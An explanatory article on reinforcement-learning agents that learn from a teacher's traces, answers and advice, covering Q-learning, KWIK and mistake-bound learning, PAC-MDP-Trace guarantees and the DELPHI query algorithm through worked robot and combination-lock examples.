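# How reinforcement-learning agents learn from a teacher's answers and unsolicited advice

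## What can a teacher tell a learning agent, and what would count as success?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns a task by acting, observing the result and receiving numerical rewards. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model that works with software tools. It has no list of correct actions to copy, so it has to work out which behaviour earns the most reward, usually through a great many attempts, some of them harmful. Since around 1990 researchers have tried to shorten this process by adding a teacher, which is a person or another program that already knows something about the task. The agent can query the teacher, usually by asking "what would you do in this state?". The teacher can also give unsolicited advice, for instance after watching the agent do badly. Papers in this field use different names for the teacher's messages,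 and they use the word "converges" for results of very different strength.

### Learning by trial and error

The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, and often a discount factor. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for each state.

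Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction in a building. If it turns left, it delivers a letter, earns a reward of 1 and is back at the junction one step later. If it turns right, it enters a corridor and earns nothing on that step, but on the next step it delivers a parcel, earns a reward of 3 and returns to the junction. If it goes straight ahead, it goes down a staircase that it cannot climb, and at the bottom it earns 0 for ever. The bottom of the staircase is a trap, a state from which the agent can never again obtain good reward.

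To compare these options, the robot needs to weigh immediate rewards against later ones. It multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ to the power k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the expected sum of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.9, always turning left is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. When the robot always turns right, the first parcel is worth 2.7 and each later parcel is worth 0.81 times the one before, for a total of 2.7/(1 − 0.81), or about 14.2. Turning right is therefore the optimal policy. With γ below 0.5, it would no longer be optimal, because the delayed parcels would be discounted too heavily.

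The robot knows none of this at the start. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out the standard methods for learning it, of which Q-learning is the simplest to follow. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it corrects the estimate:

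Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent just found and what it expected.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could get stuck. If all the estimates start at zero and the robot happens to turn left first, left looks better than anything else and the robot never discovers the parcel. The agent therefore explores, commonly by the ε-greedy rule, under which it takes a random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Random actions will eventually lead the robot to the parcel, but also down the stairs. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain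 that a teacher's advice during exploration can steer the agent towards promising parts of the task and supply a safe action when disaster is near.

### What the teacher sends, and who starts

The simplest message is an action for the current state, such as "turn right". In the usual arrangement, as García and Fernández describe it, the agent takes the action as if it had chosen it, receives the real reward and updates its estimates as normal. A less specific message names a few acceptable actions and lets the agent choose among them.

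A trace gives the agent much more information. The teacher carries out the task, and the agent gets the whole record of states, actions and rewards, including those from places it has never visited. Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish such demonstrations, which require the teacher to perform the task, from advice, which does not. The distinction matters in practice because many people can see that a robot arm is moving badly but can't operate it themselves.

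The teacher can also judge an action the agent has already taken. Najar and Chetouani call this evaluative feedback if it amounts to "good" or "bad", and corrective feedback if it includes the action the agent should have taken. If the teacher only says "bad" after our robot turns left, the robot still has two other actions to choose from, one of which leads to the staircase.

A person may press the same button to give an agent a reward or a judgement, and the difference lies in how the agent uses the resulting number. If the agent adds the number to the task's own reward (reward shaping), the learning rule carries the effect back to earlier actions that led up to the praised one. An agent that treats the number as a judgement of a single action applies it only to that action. A separate literature on learning from human praise has developed around this difference.

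Some advice is a general rule that a teacher can write down before learning begins. García and Fernández cite an example from a simulated football game in which one team tries to keep the ball. The rule is that the player with the ball should hold it while the nearest opponent is at least eight metres away.

In principle, the agent can request any of these messages or the teacher can volunteer them. An agent that asks needs some measure of its own ignorance. It doesn't need one if the teacher volunteers, but then the teacher has to keep watching, which García and Fernández count as a real burden, and the early systems had no rule for the best moment to step in. The most familiar request is for an action, but in Wilson and Fern's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, the agent shows an expert two short runs from the same state and asks which is better.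 Traces often arrive unasked. In *Generalizing Apprenticeship Learning across Hypothesis Classes*, by Walsh, Subramanian and colleagues (2010), the teacher can watch a whole episode and then, if it believes it has a better policy, run the task itself from the same starting point.

### Advice-takers and agents that ask

The idea is nearly as old as artificial intelligence. In 1950, Alan Turing suggested teaching a machine the way one teaches a child, and in 1959 John McCarthy described an "Advice Taker", a program that would learn by being told. The first working advice-taker, from around 1980, played cards using rules and heuristics that its designers wrote in LISP.

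Researchers brought teaching into reinforcement learning because trial and error was slow. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) compared eight learning designs with this problem in mind, and teaching was one of the remedies. In the same year, *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992) gave a human teacher a simple interface to a learning agent. The teacher watched and supplied an action whenever it seemed necessary; otherwise the agent followed its own developing policy.

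*Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) also relied on an observer who volunteered advice, but this observer wrote it as small programs. The system inserted each program into the neural network that computed the agent's action values. Later rewards could strengthen or weaken the advice, so a poor suggestion need not do lasting harm. The fuller version, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), reported that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward whenever it was given during training, and that a second piece of advice could add to the gain from an earlier one.

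In the "ask for help" agents of Jeffery Clouse's 1996 doctoral dissertation at the University of Massachusetts, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, the learner rather than the teacher decides when to consult the teacher. García and Fernández describe two versions. In uniform asking, the agent spreads its questions evenly across training, and a parameter sets the share of steps on which it asks. In uncertainty asking, the agent compares its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state and asks if they are nearly equal, on the assumption that it then does not know which action to take.

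García and Fernández point out that the theory fails in mazes, and the junction shows why. For a robot that has learned everything, turning right is worth 14.2 and turning left 13.8. The values are close because a robot that turns left can be back one step later and go right. Most choices in a maze are like this, so an agent with perfect knowledge would still find its Q-values nearly equal and keep asking. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) later found a better use for the gap between Q-values. They computed it from the teacher's fully learned Q-values and used it to measure the importance of a state, so that a teacher with a limited number of messages could save them for states where the choice matters. At the junction, where the staircase is one of the options, the gap is 14.2. In the corridor, where the robot has only one possible action, it is zero.

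Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, later treated asking as one more action in the MDP, with a fixed cost. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies this design to language models. A controller learns by reinforcement when an agent should consult a stronger model, using action values that account for the cost of consulting.

### How this differs from imitation

In most of this work the agent still receives the task's own reward, but two neighbouring fields don't use it. Imitation learning uses only the teacher's behaviour. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes one form, in which a program takes the logged data of skilled human operators and outputs a control strategy. Their early clones could do the job but were brittle. A clone also cannot detect that its teacher could do better, so if the teacher at the junction always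 turns left, the clone will too.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function behind a teacher's states and actions. It might well infer from the same left-turning teacher that letters matter more than parcels. Walsh and colleagues stress that their agent, by contrast, sees the actual rewards and tries to maximise them. It can therefore learn from a mediocre teacher and then outperform it. Wilson and Fern's agent is closer to imitation, since it aims to recover a policy that the expert has in mind.

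### Four things "converges" can mean

The experiments of the 1990s showed that a teacher speeds up learning, but not what policy the agent ends up with. Likewise, the training plots in *Ask Your Advisor* show what the controller did but don't establish that its policy converges. Theorists have tried to address this problem with at least four kinds of guarantee.

The oldest criterion for success is optimality in the limit, which means that the agent's policy approaches an optimal one as the number of steps grows without bound. Q-learning meets this criterion in a finite MDP if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and lowers its learning rate on a suitable schedule. However, the number of steps needed may be exponential in the size of the problem. And if the agent explores by taking a random action with a fixed probability ε, it will keep losing reward even after it has learned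 the best actions.

A PAC-MDP ("probably approximately correct") guarantee limits the number of bad steps an agent takes. A step is bad if the agent's behaviour at that point is worth less than the optimum by more than ε (here a tolerance, not the exploration rate). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is at most a polynomial that depends on the size of the problem, ε, δ and the discount factor. The bad steps may come at any time.

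An agent with a teacher can be held to a more modest standard, which is to do at least about as well as the teacher. Walsh and colleagues formalize this as PAC-MDP-Trace, a variant of PAC-MDP. A trace is valid if, from the start of that episode, the teacher's policy is worth more than the agent's by more than ε. An agent meets the definition if, with probability 1 − δ, it receives only polynomially many valid traces in its lifetime. They derive such bounds from two older models of learning, KWIK and the mistake bound. In KWIK, the learner may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. In the mistake-bound model, it must always predict and may be wrong only a limited number of times. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that, in the limit, the value of their agent's policy equals or exceeds that of its mentor's policy and the probability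 of a query falls to zero.

The remaining kind of guarantee concerns regret, the total reward the agent has lost by time T compared with a reference policy, which may be the optimal one or the teacher's. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, the average loss is a tenth of a unit after 100 steps and a hundredth after 10,000. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm whose regret and number of queries are both sublinear in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Either result would be easy to achieve alone. A robot could avoid regret against its teacher by asking at every step, but it would never learn to act without help. It could also avoid queries by never asking, but it might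 then keep losing reward.

An agent can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose again that the teacher at the junction always turns left, and that a robot asks once and repeats the answer for ever. The robot matches its teacher exactly, with one query and zero regret against the teacher's policy. But it is neither optimal in the limit nor PAC-MDP, because its behaviour is worth 4.2 less than the optimum at every step.

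Suppose a robot without a teacher turns left for nine steps and tries the stairs on the tenth, with nobody to carry it back up. It has made at most ten mistakes by the PAC-MDP count. Every policy is worth 0 at the bottom of the stairs, so whatever the robot does there is optimal and adds no mistakes. Its regret against the left-turning teacher is 991 after 1,000 steps and 9,991 after 10,000, and it keeps rising by 1 per step.

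The two verdicts differ because they start the comparison at different points. PAC-MDP evaluates the agent from its current state. Cohen and Hutter likewise compare agent and mentor from the history the agent has actually experienced, so a robot at the foot of the stairs would count as equal to a mentor who is just as stuck (their assumptions require a tiny positive reward there, but this doesn't affect the comparison). A separate theorem in their paper deals with preventing the agent from causing such events. Walsh and colleagues compare from the start of each episode, and a new episode puts the robot back at the junction. Regret in a world without resets is measured from the first step, so the loss from the fall keeps counting for the rest of the agent's life.

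## What can an agent learn with a teacher that it cannot learn alone?

The robot at the junction could learn without a teacher. It has only three actions, and if someone carried it back up the stairs after each fall, it would find the parcels by itself within a few attempts. A teacher matters far more in a task where an agent alone would need more steps than it could ever take.

Whitehead (1991) gave an early argument that such tasks are common. The analysis covers tasks in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. A Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero acts at random until it first reaches the goal, because its estimates stay at zero until then. Whitehead expects that in many interesting tasks a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. For example, someone who fits engine parts together at random mostly makes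 useless or harmful moves.

Small differences in these odds have large effects. Suppose the agent starts 10 steps from the goal, the outer edge of the state space is 50 steps from the goal, and every action moves the agent one step closer or one step further away (except that an outward step at the edge leaves it where it is). If both directions are equally likely, the agent takes 910 steps on average to reach the goal. If the chance of moving away is 55%, it takes about 1.1 million steps. When the agent is more likely to move away than closer, the expected time grows exponentially with the distance from the goal to the outer edge.

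Whitehead then adds a critic who watches the agent and marks each action as good or bad. The agent keeps a running average of these marks for each state and action, and adds it to the Q-value when choosing what to do. Each mark arrives after the agent has acted, so the marks help most if the agent can undo its actions. If it can undo every action that the critic marks as bad, its expected time is at most proportional to the length of the shortest path. In the example this is about 34 steps, and it would stay the same if the outer edge were 5,000 steps away. The same kind of bound holds for an agent that watches a skilled agent perform the same task, if the watching agent can recognise the other's states, actions and rewards, and starts again whenever it has gone too long without success.

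### Optimism about the unknown

The solo agent in this comparison explores badly. Its Q-values stay at zero, so it has no record of what it has tried and keeps repeating it. A solo agent that kept such a record might do much better, and the KWIK model describes one way to keep it.

A KWIK learner receives a stream of inputs, here state-action pairs. For each input, it must either predict the outcome or answer "I don't know", after which it sees the outcome, perhaps with some noise. A class of environments is KWIK-learnable if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction is within ε of the truth and the number of "I don't know" answers is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. In a small MDP, the learner can do this by counting. It answers "I don't know" about an action in a state until the agent has tried that action there often enough, then predicts the frequencies it has observed.

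This is enough for efficient exploration because the agent can fill each gap in its knowledge with the best outcome imaginable and plan as if that outcome were certain. A robot that has never turned right at the junction would assume that turning right pays 3 on every step for ever, which is worth 30 at γ = 0.9. Turning left is worth 10, so the robot goes right to find out. In general, an optimistic plan can turn out in two ways. It may lead the agent to something unknown, and then the agent learns from it, which can happen only polynomially many times. Otherwise the plan stays where the predictions are accurate, so the agent earns roughly what it expected. Since the agent overestimated everything it did not know, what it expected was at least about as good as the optimum. The agent is therefore PAC-MDP. (The same optimism sends the robot down the staircase, which the PAC-MDP count treats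 as a single mistake.)

Walsh and colleagues put the number of "I don't know" answers for an MDP with S states and A actions at order S²A/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. If Whitehead's task is on a two-dimensional grid, the number of states grows only with the square of the distance to the outer edge, so an optimistic agent would reach the goal in polynomial time without a critic. On such grids, Whitehead's exponential gap results from aimless wandering, and better exploration removes it.

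### The combination lock

Better exploration does not help with every problem. Walsh and colleagues use the example of a combination lock. Suppose it has 20 two-way switches, exactly one setting opens it, and nothing happens at any other setting. An optimistic agent will try one setting after another, but each failure rules out only that setting, so the agent may have to try all 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them. A KWIK learner does no better, since it has to answer "I don't know" about every new setting. The number of tries is still polynomial in the number of states, as the theory guarantees, but the number of states doubles with each extra switch.

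With a teacher, the agent needs only one trace, because it sees the positions of all 20 switches when the teacher opens the lock.

The theory behind this example began with questions rather than traces. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) studies a learner that has to identify an unknown set, such as the settings that open a lock. A membership query asks whether one item belongs to the set, which is equivalent to trying one setting on the lock. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete description of the set, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, an item that belongs to the proposed set or the true set but not both. In Angluin's illustration, a learner trying to work out which poker hands beat which proposes that the first hand wins whenever it contains two or three cards of equal value. The teacher can refute this with a pair of twos that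 loses to a pair of jacks.

How much a counterexample helps depends on what the learner may propose. Suppose each proposal must take the form "this setting, and no other, opens the lock". An unhelpful teacher can always return the proposed setting as the counterexample, which rules out only that setting. Angluin shows that the learner may then need 2^n − 1 queries for n switches, even if it can also make membership queries.

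If the learner may propose any set, it can propose that no setting opens the lock, and the only possible counterexample is the combination. Angluin's general method for this case is a majority vote, in which the learner proposes the set of items that more than half of the remaining candidates contain. Every counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so N candidates take at most about log₂ N queries, or about 20 for the lock. The lock actually takes only one, because almost all the candidates agree that any given setting leaves it shut, so the majority vote proposes that no setting opens it.

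### Why a mistake bound is not enough for an agent on its own

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, arrived at nearly the same theory without letting the learner ask questions. In the mistake-bound model, the learner receives an input, predicts yes or no, and finds out whether it was right. An adversary may choose the inputs and their order, and the learner is judged by the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. Littlestone proves that a learner that makes at most M mistakes can identify the target with at most M + 1 equivalence queries, by proposing its current rule and treating each counterexample as a mistake. Conversely, a method that needs Q queries yields a learner that makes at most Q mistakes.

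By this measure the lock is trivial to learn, because a learner that predicts "stays shut" for every setting until it sees the lock open makes only one mistake.

An agent that planned with this learner on its own would never find the combination. The model predicts that every setting fails, so the planner finds nothing worth trying, and the agent never makes the one mistake that would reveal the answer. A mistake bound limits errors only on the inputs the learner receives, and an agent largely chooses its own inputs. Its designers could change the default prediction to "opens", but the agent would then try setting after setting and make up to 1,048,575 mistakes. The learner also doesn't track which predictions are uncertain, so the agent can't explore by assuming that uncertain settings will work.

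Accuracy is a poor measure here because a rule that is wrong about only one setting in a million can still be wrong about the only one that matters. Similarly, Angluin showed that a learner needs only a number of random examples proportional to n to be approximately right, with high probability, about a hidden string of n binary digits. It can do this without ever seeing the string, because missing a string that rarely comes up adds little to its error.

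A teacher's trace solves the problem by giving the agent the missing input. The agent can then use a model that is pessimistic by default, because it no longer relies on its own exploration to correct the model.

### Switches that do not matter

Suppose 5 of the 20 switches have no effect, and the agent doesn't know which. Searching alone becomes easier because 32 settings now open the lock, and an agent that tries settings in random order needs about 32,000 tries on average. One trace from a teacher still shows the agent a setting that works. But if some switches are stuck at the start of each episode, the agent can't always copy that setting, so it has to learn which switches matter.

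The standard method is a conjunction learner. A conjunction is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down". The learner starts with all 40 possible conditions, two for each switch, and predicts that the lock will open only if every condition on its list holds. No setting of the switches can satisfy the initial list, because it requires each switch to be both up and down. The first trace shows one position for each switch, so the learner deletes the 20 conditions that the trace contradicts.

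With the remaining 20 conditions, the agent can open the lock whenever it can reproduce the first trace. Suppose that switch 7 has no effect and that one day it is stuck in the other position. The agent predicts that the lock will stay shut, the teacher opens it anyway, and the agent deletes the condition on switch 7. Any later trace from which the agent learns something must also contradict at least one condition, and it can contradict only the 5 superfluous ones, because the lock never opens when any of the other 15 switches is in the wrong position. The agent therefore needs at most 1 + 5 = 6 useful traces. Walsh and colleagues count one trace for each irrelevant tumbler; the 6 here also includes the first trace.

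The list always contains the conditions that matter, so the learner is never wrong when it predicts that the lock will open. It therefore learns only from successes. A KWIK learner couldn't work this way, because the prediction that the lock will stay shut is only a guess, and a KWIK learner isn't allowed to guess.

KWIK learning works when only a small constant number k of the switches matter. The learner can list all conjunctions of k conditions, roughly n^k of them, and cross out those that turn out to be wrong. The more switches that have to be right at the same time, the more the agent needs a teacher. With only two, a quarter of all settings open the lock, so the agent would succeed by accident.

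### A definition that covers both kinds of learning

Real tasks often combine a lock with some randomness, and the original mistake-bound model does not allow for noise. Walsh and colleagues therefore define a mistake-bounded predictor (MBP), which must predict an outcome for every input and then receives the true outcome, perhaps with noise. A prediction counts as a mistake if it is off by more than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes must be at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the complexity of the class of environments.

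Every KWIK-learnable class is also MBP-learnable. The predictor makes an arbitrary guess whenever the KWIK learner would answer "I don't know", so the limit on "I don't know" answers becomes a limit on mistakes. Every class with a mistake bound is also MBP-learnable, because mistake-bound learning is the special case of MBP learning without noise.

Walsh and colleagues also show how to combine predictors. If the lock guards a box containing a random sum of money, one learner can work out which settings open the lock while another estimates the average payment. The agent must be able to tell from each outcome whether the lock opened. If an open box sometimes paid the same as a closed one, the agent wouldn't know which learner to correct.

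Walsh and colleagues prove that an agent planning with an MBP model of the transitions and rewards needs only polynomially many valid traces. MBP learnability is therefore sufficient for a problem to be teachable in their sense, but they do not show that it is necessary.

### A few questions in a very large problem

The lock has a compact description, but many tasks have far too many states to list and no such rule to find. Designers therefore give the agent features of each state, such as distances and speeds, and hope that value depends on them in a simple way. In linear value approximation, the value of a state is a weighted sum of d known features, and the agent has to find the d weights. *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets* (Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of results showing that this can be hard even when the optimal value function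 has exactly this form. The agent may need a number of samples that is exponential in d or in the episode length H, even if it can sample transitions from any state it likes.

Amortila and colleagues prove that a teacher can remove this exponential cost under three assumptions:

- The agent can ask the teacher for its action in any state. The teacher follows a fixed deterministic policy, which need not be optimal.
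- The value function of the teacher's policy is linear in the d known features. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the vector of unknown weights has length at most B, which the agent knows.
- After each step, the agent can return to the state it has just left.

Under these conditions, their algorithm, DELPHI, finds a policy whose value is at most ε below the teacher's, with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs on the order of d log(B/ε) queries and d²H⁵AB⁴/ε⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. The number of queries does not depend on the number of states or the length of an episode. Amortila and colleagues estimate that earlier methods of interactive imitation would need about dH⁴/ε² queries.

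DELPHI guesses a set of weights and then checks it. It picks the weights that give the starting state the highest value among all those that agree with the teacher's answers so far. The agent then runs episodes, and in each state it looks for an action that fits the guess, one for which the reward plus the guessed value of the next state equals, on average, the guessed value of the current state. It measures these averages by taking each action many times, going back to the same state after each try. If it finds fitting actions throughout enough episodes, the agent earns about the value it guessed. That value is at least about as high as the teacher's, because the teacher's true weights were among the candidates and the agent chose the most optimistic.

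If no action fits in some state, the teacher's action doesn't fit there either, so the guess must be wrong. The agent asks only when this happens. The answer gives it a linear equation that the true weights satisfy and the guess does not. Because the guess satisfied all the earlier equations, the new one cannot follow from them. At most d + 1 such equations can be independent, so an agent that could measure every average exactly would never ask more than d + 1 questions. The logarithmic factor in the bound allows for sampling error.

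Amortila and colleagues construct tasks that satisfy all three assumptions, but where any agent with a polynomial exploration budget must query the teacher at least about √d times to come within 0.01 of the teacher's value. If the teacher's policy, rather than its value function, is linear in the features, this lower bound rises to about d. They leave open whether the number of queries needed in the first case is closer to √d or to d, and write that either answer would surprise them.

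The tasks behind these lower bounds resemble combination locks. The agent has to find a hidden string of binary digits. Each action flips one digit, and the agent gets a reward only near the right string. An answer from the teacher reveals only one flip, so the agent has to keep asking, whereas a trace would show it a whole sequence of flips at once.

The theorem guarantees that the teacher has little to do, but not that the amount of exploration is practical. With 10 features, episodes of 20 steps, 3 actions, B = 20 and ε = 0.1, the expression for the number of steps comes to about 1.5 × 10^18. This is an upper limit, and DELPHI may need far fewer steps in a given task, but a polynomial bound alone doesn't show that the method is practical. The method also assumes that the agent can return to earlier states, which is easy in a simulator but hard with a physical robot. Amortila and colleagues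 do not know whether their method extends to agents that can't go back.

### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

All of these gaps concern the hardest tasks in some family, which are hard for unusual reasons. The lock gives no sign of progress until every relevant switch is right. If each switch clicked on reaching its correct position, an agent could open the lock alone in at most 40 flips, by testing each switch once and flipping it back if it was right to begin with. Amortila and colleagues observe that a single query would solve most of the earlier constructions in which learning alone takes exponential time. Those tasks offer an enormous number of actions, one of which practically solves the problem, so the teacher only has to name it. Such examples prove that a teacher can be indispensable, but they don't show how often tasks in a warehouse or an office are like this. Whitehead also warns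 that the results apply only to a restricted class of tasks. In the 50-step example with even odds, the critic's help would reduce 910 steps to about 30, which is a useful saving, but an agent could still manage the 910 steps alone.

How much an agent gains from querying a teacher also depends on what the agent can represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study agents that see no rewards and are trained only to match an expert's performance. If the agent's model can represent the expert's value function, the agent can succeed by querying the expert in the states it visits, and the number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions. They prove that recorded demonstrations alone are not enough under the same assumption, because the number needed can grow with the number of states or with the complexity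 of the expert's possible policies. However, they also cite earlier work in which the apparent advantage of interactive queries over plain imitation disappears once the learner can represent the expert's policy accurately.

None of these bounds counts the work the teacher did to acquire its knowledge. If the teacher also had to find the combination by search, then it made the million tries instead of the agent. Teaching reduces the total number of tries when the teacher has the knowledge for some other reason, for instance because a person set the lock, or when many agents can use the results of one teacher's search.

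## Does advice after a poor episode guarantee good behaviour?

Walsh and colleagues proved that an agent with an MBP model needs only polynomially many valid traces when the teacher stays silent until the agent has finished an episode. The agent will therefore do much worse than its teacher in only a limited number of episodes. Whether that is good behaviour depends on how good the teacher is and when the teacher decides to speak.

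### The protocol

The task is divided into episodes of at most H steps, and the start state s₀ may vary between episodes. The agent knows the states, the actions and the discount factor, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. It acts until the episode ends, seeing each reward and next state. The teacher may respond only after the episode ends, with a trace that starts from the same s₀.

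The trace begins at s₀, so it may never pass through the state where the agent made its mistake. If the agent drove into a cul-de-sac, the teacher shows it a route that avoids the cul-de-sac, but not how to get out of it.

The algorithm, MBP-Agent, uses one MBP learner for the transitions and another for the rewards. At each step, a planner computes the best policy under the two learners' current model, and the agent takes that policy's action. Both learners then update on what happened. If the agent receives a trace at the end of the episode, the learners also update on every step of it. The agent never explores on purpose, so it doesn't try an action that its model predicts will fail.

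Let V_T and V_A be the true values, from s₀, of the teacher's policy and of the policy the agent has just used. A trace is valid if V_T − ε > V_A. PAC-MDP-Trace requires a polynomial limit on the number of valid traces, which may depend on the size of the environment's description, the number of actions, the largest reward and 1/(1 − γ). Any agent meets the letter of this definition if its teacher gives no traces. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, in *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, restate it as a limit on the number of episodes in which V_A < V_T − ε. The two versions agree if the teacher gives a trace after every such episode.

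### Explore, exploit or explain

An agent that trusts its model completely might settle into a poor routine whose results always match the model's predictions. The proof shows that the teacher's trace will then contradict the model somewhere.

Let U_A and U_T be the values that the agent's model assigns to the same two policies. Call a state-action pair known if the model currently predicts its outcome accurately, and unknown otherwise. The agent can't tell which pairs are known. The proof relies on a simulation lemma, a standard result that a policy has nearly the same value in two MDPs if they agree closely on the pairs it visits. Walsh and colleagues choose the learners' tolerances so that these values differ by at most ε/2. So if a policy's predicted and true values differ by more than ε/2, running the policy in the real environment has a fair chance of reaching an unknown pair.

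There are three possibilities for an episode:

- Explore: U_A and V_A differ by more than ε/2. The agent's policy doesn't work as predicted, so the agent has a fair chance of running into an unknown pair and correcting its model from its own experience.
- Exploit: U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other, and V_A ≥ V_T − ε. The agent is doing about as well as the teacher, or better.
- Explain: U_A and V_A are within ε/2 of each other, but V_A < V_T − ε. The agent gets what it expected, so its own experience gives it no reason to change.

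In the explain case, U_T ≤ U_A, because the planner could have chosen the teacher's policy and found nothing better than its own. Therefore

U_T ≤ U_A ≤ V_A + ε/2 < V_T − ε/2.

The agent's model undervalues the teacher's policy by more than ε/2, so by the simulation lemma the teacher has a fair chance of passing through a state-action pair the agent doesn't yet know. If it does, the agent learns from the trace what happens there.

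Suppose the teacher at the junction always turns right. The robot has learned that turning left gives a reward of 1, and it predicts that any untried action will change nothing and give no reward. It expects a return of 10 and gets it. Its model gives the teacher's policy a value of 0, although the true value is 14.2. With ε = 1, the chain of inequalities is 0 ≤ 10 ≤ 10.5 < 13.7. One trace corrects the model's errors about the corridor and the parcel, and from then on the robot turns right. Unlike the optimistic robot, it had no reason to try the staircase.

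The theorem follows from counting mistakes. Whenever an unknown pair appears, one of the learners makes a mistake, and an MBP learner makes only polynomially many. A valid trace can arrive only after an explore or explain episode, because V_A is within ε of V_T when the agent exploits. The number of valid traces is therefore also polynomial.

Walsh and colleagues say that the unknown pair turns up "with high probability", but the lemmas behind the proof guarantee less. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) gives a version for episodes of fixed length H with known rewards of at most R. It bounds the gap between predicted and true value by H²κR + ηHR, where κ is the model's error on known pairs and η is the probability that the policy reaches an unknown pair. If κ is at most ε/(4H²R), a gap of more than ε/2 implies only that η exceeds ε/(4HR).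 With 20-step episodes, rewards of up to 3 and ε = 1, this lower bound on η is 1 in 240, so a teacher could give hundreds of valid traces before one taught the agent anything.

*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) compares the same problem to tossing a weighted coin. If the coin lands heads with probability p, k heads will appear, with probability 1 − δ, within a number of tosses proportional to (k/p) ln(1/δ). By Abbeel and Ng's version of this count, an agent that needs 6 informative traces, when each trace has a 1 in 240 chance of being informative, could need about 4,300 traces to be 95% sure of getting them. The bound is still polynomial, but it can be far larger than the number of mistakes. The extra factor disappears when the environment and policies are deterministic, because the teacher's run is then certain to contain an unknown pair.

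Noise also makes the required accuracy hard to reach. For γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and values of up to 30, Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison's tolerances come to about 0.003 for rewards and 0.00001 for transitions. A learner can pick up a deterministic rule exactly from a few examples, but it would need billions of samples to estimate a probability to within 0.00001. These are worst-case settings, and the experiments below needed far less data.

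### As good as the teacher

If the teacher at the junction always turns left, the pessimistic robot will learn only to turn left. Every later episode counts as exploitation, so the robot can receive no more valid traces, and it meets the guarantee without ever finding the parcels. If the teacher is optimal, V_T is the best possible value, and the same theorem guarantees that the agent is near-optimal from the start state in all but polynomially many episodes.

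MBP-Agent sometimes outperforms its teacher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The agent also can't detect when it has caught up, as Walsh and colleagues point out, so the teacher has to keep watching.

The proof also assumes that the true environment belongs to the class the learners are designed for. Suppose a lock opens only when all 20 switches are up or all 20 are down, a rule that is not a conjunction. A conjunction learner that sees the all-up setting keeps 20 conditions, from "switch 1 is up" to "switch 20 is up". If a switch later gets stuck down, the teacher uses the all-down setting, and the learner deletes all 20 conditions. It then predicts that every setting opens the lock. Since it learns only by deleting conditions, neither its own failures nor further traces can correct it.

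The step U_T ≤ U_A also depends on the planner. If the planner finds only an approximately best policy, the margin in the proof shrinks by the size of the planner's error, and the learners must be more accurate to compensate. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on Abbeel and Ng's similar method, notes that such an agent builds an approximate policy on top of an approximate model, and asks whether one could merge the two steps.

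### When the teacher should speak

The protocol doesn't say how the teacher decides that it has a better policy. Walsh and colleagues suggest a test and use it in their experiments. Let Q_T(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy from then on. The teacher gives a trace if, at any step t of the episode,

Q_T(s_t, a_t) < V_T(s_t) − ε.

In other words, the agent took at least one action that looks worse than the teacher's by more than ε. This is easier than judging a whole policy, but it's not the same as the definition of a valid trace. A standard identity connects the two:

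V_T(s₀) − V_A(s₀) = the expected sum over t of γᵗ [ V_T(s_t) − Q_T(s_t, a_t) ],

where the states and actions are those the agent's policy produces. The definition concerns the whole sum, whereas the test looks at one bracket at a time and ignores the discount.

The test can therefore miss a bad policy whose mistakes are all small. Suppose the teacher always turns right at the junction, the robot always turns left, and ε = 0.5. Turning left once and then following the teacher's policy is worth 13.8, compared with 14.2 for following the teacher's policy throughout. The loss of about 0.4 is below ε, so the test never triggers. But the robot makes this mistake at every step, and its policy is worth 4.2 less than the teacher's. To rule this out, the teacher would have to use a threshold of ε(1 − γ), which is 0.05 in this example.

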